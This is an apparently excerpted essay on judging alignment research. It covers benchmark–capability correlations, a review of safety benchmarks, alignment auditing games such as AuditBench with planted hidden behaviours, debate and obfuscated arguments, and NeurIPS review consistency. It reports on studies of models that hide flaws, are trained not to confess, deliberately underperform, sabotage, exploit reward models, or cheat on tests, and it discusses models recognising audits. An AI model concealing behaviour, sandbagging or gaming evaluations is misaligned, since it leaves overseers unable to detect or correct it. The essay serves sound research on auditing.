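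A high correlation doesn't establish the cause. The companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case capabilities and safety scores would rise together even if greater capability did nothing for safety. A cleaner way to judge a technique is to apply it to only one of two otherwise identical models and compare them, as Wichers and colleagues did with inoculation prompting. *Safetywashing* acknowledges this but argues that researchers are unlikely to stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a bigger model is an easy way to raise the score. It recommends reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capabilities.

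A low correlation with capabilities does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by coin flips would have a correlation of about zero, and so would one that measured some harmless habit of style. A negative correlation does not show quality either, since the biosecurity score falls simply because more capable models know more biology.

The paper also concludes, much more boldly, that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide to research, partly because standard alignment benchmarks mostly measure ability. The correlations are weak evidence against the theory, though they are good evidence against the benchmarks. Those benchmarks record which answers people or AI judges prefer in ordinary conversation, and a theorist worried about a model that pleases its judges while pursuing another goal would expect such a test to miss the problem.

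### What the benchmarks leave out

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using ideas from safety engineering. They found that 170 (81%) test only for risks people already understand, with fixed prompts such as known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of expected failures. Five cover problems that specialists have documented but safety testers rarely consider, and only two look for failures nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

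This is the review's most important finding for alignment. A system that deceived its overseers in a new way could pass every test in the first group. Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so a reader may easily take a good score as reassurance about risks the benchmark never tested.

The review also found that 79% of benchmarks mainly report pass or fail rates. Such a rate treats a rude remark and a recipe for a weapon alike if both count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. A failure rate also says little about how often the failure will happen in use, so Yu and colleagues propose an adjustment:

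estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate or toxicity (4.9% versus 2.2%). Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common in a large sample of real conversations. Together, these figures give an estimated failure frequency of about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity.

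The team made a similar calculation for teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on several rough assumptions, including one about how often teenagers have such conversations. Alignment researchers don't have even rough figures for the failures that worry them most. Nobody knows how often a future system would have an opportunity to deceive its developers, so researchers can't use a failure rate to estimate the harm.

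The review makes ten recommendations. Benchmark designers should state what they leave out, search more openly for unknown failures, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. They should weight failures by how often the situation occurs, justify their severity levels, and report uncertainty. They should also define the harm they mean, record exact model and prompt versions, draw test cases from real use, and revise the benchmark with help from the people affected. These recommendations are sensible, but following all ten would still not show whether a model behaves well only because it is being tested.

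A single overall score can also hide changes in how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studied the wider misbehaviour that can follow when developers train a model on a narrow bad habit. The researchers tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models trained on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. If a fix replaced one kind of misbehaviour with a more dangerous kind that was equally frequent, the overall score would stay the same.

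### Scoring the auditor

Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, proposed a different kind of score in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. He wants to measure how good tools are for finding out whether a model is safe. People who design model architectures have the clear task of reducing a model's prediction errors for a given amount of training. He suggests that auditing researchers should similarly have the task of building tools that make an AI auditing agent more successful on a standard set of test cases.

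The test cases are auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. This gives the auditors' work a known right answer, which research on sparse autoencoders lacked. Anthropic ran an early game with four teams of human researchers. It involved reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The audited model's hidden goal was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, including exploiting their errors. Three of the four teams found this goal.

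People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh hundreds of times. Researchers can therefore run the agent on the same flawed model, change only its tools, and compare success rates. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that investigated the same model won 13% of the time. It often fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal workings and for searching its training data were key to winning. A second agent, which holds many probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review its transcripts.

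Those experiments had only one model for open-ended investigation, so the researchers improved their agent on the same game they used to test it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, built a set of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave four versions of each behaviour. Before the training against confessing, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

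The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and ends with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another AI model judges at least one guess to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a helper model to write many openings of texts, had the audited model continue them without the usual chat format, and gave the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

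Some tools made the auditing agent worse. One altered the model's activations to make the model more honest, but the altered model often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A test of the tool on its own might have counted the extra confessions as a success, which is a good reason to measure whether the agent reaches the right answer.

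But the measure also depends on the auditor. In one case, the auditing agent had summaries that described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic, and misread this as flattery. A stronger agent might have used the same evidence correctly, so a tool could score poorly because the agent is weak. The scoring is also generous because it allows ten guesses. An auditor who names nine imaginary problems and one real one succeeds, although a developer acting on the report would waste a lot of time.

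A commenter on Marks's essay doubts that average success rates matter much at this stage. He expects most methods to succeed nearly always or hardly ever on a given flaw, so he would rather know whether a tool obviously solves a case than whether it raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. *AuditBench* partly supports this. On one model, the basic agent found the flaw, opposition to AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 runs, but with some tools it found it in 14 or 15. On another flaw, deferring to users who are wrong, a tool raised the total from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, a large gain that still left 23 failures. A researcher choosing tools would learn more from these separate results than from the average.

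### An example: comparing two models

Marks gives the example of model diffing, which looks for differences between two models, such as the same model before and after further training. Researchers have often tested diffing methods by checking whether the output seems to reflect real differences. Marks would instead give the output to an auditing agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers, for example, that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave generally.

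Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a test of roughly this form. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and the higher the score, the more likely the model is to choose that token. On ordinary web text, their method computes

Δ = score after training − score before training

for every token at each position. It lists the tokens with the largest increases and counts which ones keep appearing. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for instance, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues gave the most frequent tokens to an agent that could also question both models, and graded its guess about the training on a scale from 1 to 5. The agent did better with these tokens than with the output of an older method, including when the researchers had mixed in up to two parts ordinary data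 for each part of special training data.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports an audit closer to the one Marks suggested. Its tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, performed about as well as the older diffing method on models trained on narrow bad behaviour. But only one of those models had begun to misbehave more widely, so the result mainly concerns finding the narrow training and provides little evidence about detecting general misalignment.

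A method's benchmark score can depend heavily on which flaws the benchmark includes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods that compare models' written answers both detected that one model gave risky financial advice. Both missed that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, and detected only that its answers had become shorter and worse. A benchmark made up of flaws like the first would have given both methods high scores.

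### Can a metric guide a young science?

Richard, a commenter on Marks's essay, objects to a "numbers-go-up" science. He argues that the biggest scientific advances introduce new concepts that change what scientists think is worth measuring, so nobody can state in advance which problems an advance should solve. If physicists had settled on a metric after Galileo, he says, they would have missed most later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers would matter. He also thinks it is healthy for new alignment researchers to be unsure what to work on. In his view, they should be trying to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and a poor metric could give them false confidence.

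Marks replies that someone who claims a new insight can validate it by solving a problem nobody else can solve. His example is the atomic physicists of 1945, who showed they were right by producing a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible. A problem can serve this purpose even if the researcher chooses it after having the insight. He agrees that a bad metric is worse than none, but says Richard should explain what is wrong with this one. An argument that great advances are unpredictable would count against proposing any concrete problem, with or without a numerical measure.

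The bomb example supports each of them on a different point, because it shows that a metric can confirm an insight without leading people to it. Explosion per gram was an excellent way to recognise that nuclear physics worked. But if a government in 1900 had told its scientists to maximise it, most would probably have worked on better chemical explosives, and few would have studied faint radiation from uranium.

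Marks's metric has the advantage of putting no limit on how a tool works, so a tool based on an entirely new theory of what happens inside models could still win the games. But the games can only include flaws that their designers can describe well enough to plant. A theory that revealed a kind of misalignment nobody can yet describe would not raise scores on the existing test set. This seems a good reason to have some researchers work without the metric, but only a weak reason to abandon it.

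Another commenter defends Marks, arguing that alignment is an engineering goal with a science project attached. He says people need AI systems to have particular properties, and engineers have sometimes been ahead of scientific understanding. He also points out that if few people can verify alignment results, newcomers must rely on a few leading researchers' opinions. A trustworthy test would reduce that reliance. How much the metric can guide research depends largely on whether success on planted flaws carries over to real ones.

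### Planted flaws and natural ones

The best tool in *AuditBench* may owe part of its success to the way the researchers planted the flaws, which is a reason for caution. On models trained on documents describing their flaws, it found the flaw more than 80% of the time, whichever method the researchers had used to prevent confessions. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on example conversations. A model trained on documents about its own bad behaviour may produce more such text when someone asks it to continue a document. A flaw that arose by accident would have no such documents behind it.

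The hardest quarter of the models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, 9 of 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models best resemble future misaligned systems, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. If the hardest quarter resembles those systems best, almost none of the additional tools tested so far are useful.

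Marks shares the worry about planted flaws. He suggests also testing auditors on models that developers have already released, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to cheat on coding tests, or a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. Those flaws arose naturally, but researchers may not know all of a model's flaws, so they can't tell whether an auditor found every one. A recent AI auditor may also have been trained on text that describes the known flaws.

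The supply of test cases for open-ended auditing has improved since Marks wrote that there was only one good one. He estimated that the original model took one person 8–12 months to build, and that a comparable one would now take 1.5–3. But the main results in *AuditBench* come from 14 behaviours planted in a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Running the agent 896 times reduces the effect of chance in its conversations but doesn't test it on any more behaviours. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the results, so practice and testing still partly overlap. This overlap will matter more as people and AI systems try harder to raise such scores, and Anthropic has already had Claude train models to do better on public alignment benchmarks.

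Concealment is harder to build into a test. The *AuditBench* models learned not to admit their behaviour but continued to show it, so an auditor could often detect a flattering model just by talking to it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. Random labelling would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Kocher and colleagues describe a harder game, in which two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and the auditors had to identify the models and the tasks. The auditors classified one of the five models correctly.

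A capable model could also recognise the audit and behave well until it ended. In 2026 Anthropic updated Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests, and began measuring how easily a judge could tell Petri's conversations from real ones. This gives researchers another score they can improve today. But a conversation that looks real to today's judge may not look real to a more capable model, which might notice details that the judge missed and the researchers hadn't thought to disguise.

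## How can progress be judged on questions that experiments cannot settle?

No experiment today can show whether a future model would detect that a realistic audit is a test, because the model does not exist yet. Alignment research has many such questions, and people have to judge proposed answers mainly by argument.

### Research people can test and research they can't

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They can check some of it by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof, and he calls the rest conceptual research. People reach a view on conceptual research by thinking and arguing, but the answer isn't available when they need it.

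Some alignment questions are clearly experimental. One is whether penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning stops it from cheating on tasks. Researchers tried this, and the penalty hid the cheating without removing it. Another is whether supervision by a weak model can bring out a stronger model's abilities, which researchers can test by training a strong model that way and measuring its performance.

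Other questions are conceptual, such as what makes something an agent (a system that pursues goals), or whether a given set of test results justifies the claim that the next, more capable system will be safe. Experiments can inform the second question, but someone still has to decide how much each result counts.

Carlsmith divides research by how it can be checked, not by how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. A question can also become testable later. Proposals for having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge were mostly conceptual in 2018, but researchers can now test parts of them.

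Carlsmith argues from the record of different fields that people judge conceptual research less well than empirical research. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and agree on a great deal, while disagreements in philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future tend to persist. Progress also seems slower in sciences where tests are harder to run, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments. As an example from alignment, Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that people had spent ten years unable to work out whether he or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, was right.

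This is an informed impression, not a survey result. The contrast with philosophy also arises partly because people tend to start calling a philosophical question science once it becomes testable, which leaves philosophy with the unsettled questions. The comparison within science is better evidence, because economists study the observable world and their questions are still harder to settle when nobody can run the experiment.

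People may agree about arguments even when they can't agree about conclusions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 hand-rated critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, AI safety and decision theory. For example, four raters gave a critique of approval voting similar overall scores, between 0.27 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but agreed less about how successfully it made its point, with scores from 0.55 to 0.94. The data are weak evidence about agreement in general, because most critiques had only one or two raters and a single person rated 946 of them. Still, a funder may be able to tell that a paper has found a serious objection to a theory without knowing whether the theory is true.

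### A hidden assumption about nerve cells

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that experiments depend on conceptual work too. The commenter had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals they release to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. As far as the commenter could tell, the shorter figure came from timing how fast the chemical cleared from the gap between two cells and assuming this happened mainly by reabsorption. The commenter believed that the chemical mostly drifts out of the gap, and that the experiment had therefore measured the speed of drift rather than reabsorption.

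The commenter then imagines a researcher who accepts only experimental evidence. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two numbers. Most other methods she tries give about 10 milliseconds, but she still gets 1 millisecond whenever she repeats that experiment. She will probably conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. It doesn't occur to her that one experiment measured something else, because nobody wrote the assumption down.

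Carlsmith replied that spotting the assumption does take conceptual thinking, but that once somebody suggested the explanation, biologists could plausibly test it, for example by blocking reabsorption and seeing whether the gap still clears in a millisecond. The commenter objected that people can usually check a reviewer's claim that an idea is missing, but have no way to check a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this difficulty affects all of science about equally, and he was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder than biology. The commenter roughly agreed on that narrower point.

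The objection weakens Carlsmith's larger argument. He is fairly optimistic about judging experimental alignment research because people have judged other experimental sciences well. He hopes that AI systems can do a lot of this research, including work on better ways to judge conceptual research. But a careful, repeatable experiment can measure the wrong thing. Research on sparse autoencoders went wrong in a similar way when teams measured reconstruction accurately and assumed that it tracked what they wanted to know. So anyone who plans to do the experimental work first and the conceptual work later will still rely on conceptual judgements from the start.

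The distinction between questions that experiments can and cannot settle still holds. No test could expose a bad definition of an agent in the way that tests on outside tasks eventually exposed the problem with reconstruction. So far, people have also found it easier to hand testable work over to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an experiment with AI systems as researchers, covered only tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure.

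### Is judging research easier than doing it?

A lack of experiments may matter less if people can recognise good research much more easily than they can produce it. Jan Leike relied on this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which he wrote while he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He hoped that AI systems would do most of the research and people would concentrate on checking it.

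He gives examples from many areas. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. His example from research is NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews together take about 12 hours. Yet the committees made the same decision to accept or reject 77% of the time.

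Some of that agreement is due to chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, of them. The reviewers agreed more often than this, but they could have done so because they shared a mistaken idea of what good research looks like. Leike claims only that the example works for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

He also argues that if evaluation were as hard as generation, alignment would be in trouble even if humans did all the research. Someone who solved it couldn't convince anyone else, so every company would have to find the solution for itself. Commenters on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post by Leike about the same plan, had the opposite worry. One thought people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, so a bad solution might convince everyone.

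Leike acknowledges that work is not always easier to check than to produce. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. A malicious AI system could also hide a flaw in a training program by controlling the program's random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

### Errors that persuade

The main objection to Leike's plan is that rewarding research for looking good also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. Suppose that a tenth of the proposals a funder receives are sound, and that her reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. The share of approved proposals that are sound is

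0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 33%

If applicants then learn what reviewers like, and 80% of the unsound proposals pass, the share of approved proposals that are sound falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.81, or 11%. The funder would do almost as well by choosing proposals at random. AI systems trained on reviewers' approval could learn what reviewers like faster than people do.

One commenter made the point with much larger numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A promising text chosen at random is then correct with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Longer scrutiny rules out more of the bad ones. One guess from the same discussion is that five years of an expert's attention would cut the promising texts to 2¹⁵⁰, but a random choice from those would still have less than a one in a quadrillion chance of being correct.

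But nobody chooses proposals at random. Another participant replied that, by the same count, nearly all human proposals would be persuasive and wrong, however clever the people who wrote them. A person trying to be right looks for ideas differently from a system that has learned only to impress. The calculation is therefore a warning about how AI systems are rewarded, and little evidence about the work of honest researchers.

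The participant who made this reply said alignment seemed to fall between mathematics, where recognising a good answer is far easier than finding one, and some other fields, where it isn't much easier because everything rests on complicated judgements. Some kinds of alignment research seemed easier to evaluate than others. The participant expected that in a short review, fooling the reviewers would be easier than satisfying them with good work, but that in a long review with well-informed critics, good work would soon become easier.

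Leike also conceded in the discussion that people without AI help would probably accept some bad AI-written proposals, although he wasn't certain that this would happen with the first useful systems. He had more hope for people working with AI assistants that point out flaws.

A disagreement about cryptography shows what such help can and can't do. One participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what a good encryption method has to withstand. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. The other side answered that recognising an attack is still easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because a working attack shows a judge that the method is broken, even though failing to find one wouldn't prove it secure.

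*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic about some alignment tasks. It argues that human judgement is systematically wrong on certain questions, so adding reviewers won't average the errors away. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. The middle position seems right for much of alignment research, but it helps little on questions where reviewers share a mistake and no experiment is available to correct it.

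### Debate as a test case

A reviewer can check a proposal in at least five ways besides deciding whether it sounds right. Debate is a good proposal to try these checks on, because people have argued about it since 2018 and it is meant to solve the problem of persuasive errors.

Debate is meant for questions that the human judge could not answer alone. Suppose one system presents a forty-step argument that a new model is safe. The judge has no time to check every step, but the opposing system can dispute a specific one, and the judge then rules on it. Researchers hope that refuting a lie will be easier than defending it. If so, a person could supervise systems with much more knowledge than she has.

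**Formalising the claim** can reveal contradictions and unstated assumptions, though it would not by itself show that this hope is justified. Researchers restate the idea in mathematics and then see what they can prove. The formal version of debate breaks a claim down into a deductive argument and assumes that a person can give a clear and correct verdict on each small part. Anyone who doubts debate can then examine that assumption.

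A proof can't show that its mathematics fits the real situation. Cooper and colleagues treat whether a formal definition matches an intuitive concept as a conceptual question in its own right. A debate about safety might include the question of how much researchers can learn about the next large model from an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed one. Experts could disagree about that, or all be wrong. The Institute's researchers think that breaking a problem into parts still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that how often this is true of alignment research is an open question.

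Testing an idea's predictions about present systems can show that the idea is already failing. If debate works, a judge who doesn't know the answer should be right more often after hearing one AI system argue for the true answer and another for a false one. Researchers can test this on any question whose answer they know and the judge does not. Cooper and colleagues cite several experiments on debate, including one by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

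That is a point in favour of debate, since more persuasive models could easily have misled the judges more. But an idea could pass every test on present models and fail later. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them. Human experts may one day be in the same position with AI research. A failed prediction, like any other poor result, may also be due to a flaw in the experiment.

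### Critics and counterexamples

**A search for counterexamples** can refute a general claim with a single case, which favourable experiments can't do. The best-known difficulty for debate is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake, so the judge has no specific step to rule on. Cooper and colleagues think the problem may be even more serious in philosophy than elsewhere.

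The Institute's researchers raise another difficulty, which arises even if every step is true. The evidence that a system is safe will probably come from many studies that share methods and assumptions. Suppose that each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing that a system is secretly working against its developers. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten also rely on an assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that they will all miss the problem if it is. The chance becomes

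0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10%

A debater could defend each study honestly and still leave the judge with an estimate a hundred times too low. The researchers say existing versions of debate have no good way to combine evidence like this.

These counterexamples count against debate, but they are still progress because anyone who proposes an improved version now has to say how it deals with them. If critics find nothing, how much that tells us depends on how good the critics are.

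Critiques can also be persuasive and wrong. One text in the dataset from Cooper and colleagues claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting what somebody believes is not a moral claim. Three expert raters scored the critique at 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the experts scored between 0.95 and 1, points out that calling all her beliefs true amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

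### Other problems and past questions

**Solving an independent problem** is evidence that an idea does more than redescribe the problem its inventors started with. Debate depends partly on an AI critic being able to improve a person's judgement, which should also be useful in ordinary work. Leike reports an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they would have unaided. He considered this a surprisingly strong result because the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were.

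It supports only part of the case for debate, because there was no dishonest opponent and finding more flaws isn't the same as reaching the right verdict. More generally, an idea that is useful on ordinary problems can still fail on the one that matters, and a correct idea about superhuman systems may not apply to any ordinary problem. A commenter on Leike's earlier post considered applying this check to people, by trusting those whose proposals had worked on other problems, but thought the same kinds of error could still get through.

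**Testing the judges on past questions** checks the people or procedure doing the evaluating. Researchers choose questions whose answers are now known, find judges who don't know the answers, and see whether the judges do better with a debate than without one. They could use a question from early 2024, such as whether sparse autoencoders would detect harmful prompts better than simple linear probes. The debaters would have to be models trained before Google DeepMind published its answer, since the answer might be in newer models' training data.

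A test like this can expose judges who are overconfident or no better than chance, but it needs many questions. A judge who gets 14 out of 20 yes-or-no questions right looks skilled, yet someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Alignment is a young field and has settled few questions. These are also unusual, because settling them usually took an experiment or a proof. Good judgement about sparse autoencoders may not carry over to questions about what an agent is.

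Cooper and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing AI judges with expert ratings of arguments, which doesn't require a known answer. The best model they tested in 2025 had a weighted error of 0.080 when ranking critiques, compared with 0.173 for random ranking. But the scores may overstate the models' ability, because the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were nearly always strong, so a judge could do well by recognising their style. A model that agreed perfectly with the experts would also share their mistakes.

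Carlsmith suggests instead that researchers write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who can't see what is wrong with them, and test whether debate helps those people find the mistakes. This would test debate on conceptual material where the researchers know the answers. But they could plant only errors they already understand, and debate is supposed to help with errors that nobody has noticed yet.

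## How far can researchers' judgements of each other's work be trusted?

Few people who need to judge a piece of alignment research have time to formalise it or look for counterexamples. A funder is more likely to ask a few researchers she respects, and she often respects them because other researchers do.

### Reasons and reputations

When alignment researchers call a paper good, they are predicting that it will help, because they can't demonstrate success on systems that don't exist yet. An unknown inventor doesn't have to rely on other people's opinions in this way, since she can prove that her flying machine works by flying it.

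Researchers can judge a paper directly, by working through its reasoning and looking for errors. They can also judge it by approval, counting it as good if respected researchers like it. Those researchers earned their own standing from others whom the field already respected. Some people in alignment call this "eigen-evaluation", after the eigenvectors used to calculate weights that depend on one another. Google's PageRank similarly gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that many important pages link to.

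Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara endorse one another's work, and Dan and Eva endorse each other's. An endorsement counts as 1 within a group and 0.1 between groups. A researcher's weight is the sum of the endorsements she receives, each multiplied by the endorser's weight.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After one round Ana has 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2 and Dan has 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the group of three holds 6.6 of the total of 9.2, or 72%. In the next round, praise from Ana, Ben and Cara counts for more than praise from Dan and Eva, and the larger group's share rises to 78%. The shares settle when a further round multiplies every weight by the same factor λ. If a is the weight of each person in the larger group and d the weight of each person in the smaller one, then

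λa = 2a + 0.2d

λd = 0.3a + d

The solution with positive weights has λ ≈ 2.06 and d ≈ 0.28a. Ana, Ben and Cara each get 28% of the total weight, and Dan and Eva each get 8%, so the larger group has 60% of the people but 84% of the influence. Under a rule closer to PageRank, where each researcher has a single vote to divide in the same proportions, the group would have 72%.

The calculation doesn't take into account who is right, so Dan and Eva get 16% between them even if their theory is correct. But one person's direct judgement can change the result greatly. If Ana reads their work and decides to endorse both of them fully, all five researchers end up with 20% each, even if she fell for a bad argument.

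Alignment researchers disagree about how far their field has to rely on researchers' approval of each other's work. Some think approval is the best method available while direct feedback is missing, as long as people keep adding their own judgements and don't just follow whoever is popular. A critic of this view gives the example of people multiplying 67 by 23 in their heads. Most will get 1,541, anyone who doubts it can ask to see the working, and nobody's reputation matters. The critic thinks alignment should work that way too, and that heavy reliance on approval is a sign of failure.

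A reader can check some steps in an alignment argument alone, as with multiplication, but experienced people can disagree about others, such as how much an experiment on a small model shows about a large one. So before counting a paper's endorsements, a funder should find out how many of the endorsers worked through it, because if nine of ten praise it only because they trust the tenth, she has only one judgement.

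Relying on researchers' approval also makes things harder for newcomers with unusual ideas. They can't prove an idea by demonstrating that it works, so they have to persuade people who receive more papers than they can read and who naturally start with the names they know.

### Two committees, the same papers

Reading a paper carefully doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict either. The 77% agreement that Leike cited comes from one of two experiments at the NeurIPS conference. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first in 2014, when they chaired the conference, and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which the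 committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

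The 2021 committees did better than chance, but the 77% agreement rate makes them look more consistent than they were. Of the 679 papers counted as agreement, both committees rejected 462 and accepted only 99, and the authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing the first reviews. Without the withdrawn papers, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6%.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for prominent presentation and the other chose 25, with 3 papers in common. That is discouraging for a funder who wants to support only the best projects.

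Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. Their model divides each score into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own view of this paper

The variance in scores had three parts: 1.28 from views of a paper that its reviewers shared, 0.24 from differences in reviewers' leniency, and 1.27 from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. After correcting for leniency, these unshared opinions therefore accounted for about half of the variation.

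Reviewers also notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed the individual criticisms in the 2021 reviews. They estimate that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that a long series of similar reviewers would raise. About a third of the criticisms also came up in the other committee. Among criticisms that a reader could check against the paper, the paper clearly refuted 18%. A language model judged this from the final versions of the papers, so some of those criticisms may have been true when written.

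Few senior committee members changed their minds after seeing the other committee's reviews. When two committees had reached different decisions on a paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior members of each committee the other's reviews. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent considered the paper a borderline case. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

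Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be perfectly consistent if they accepted papers for having many references. They see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because committees that always made the same mistake would keep rejecting the same kind of paper.

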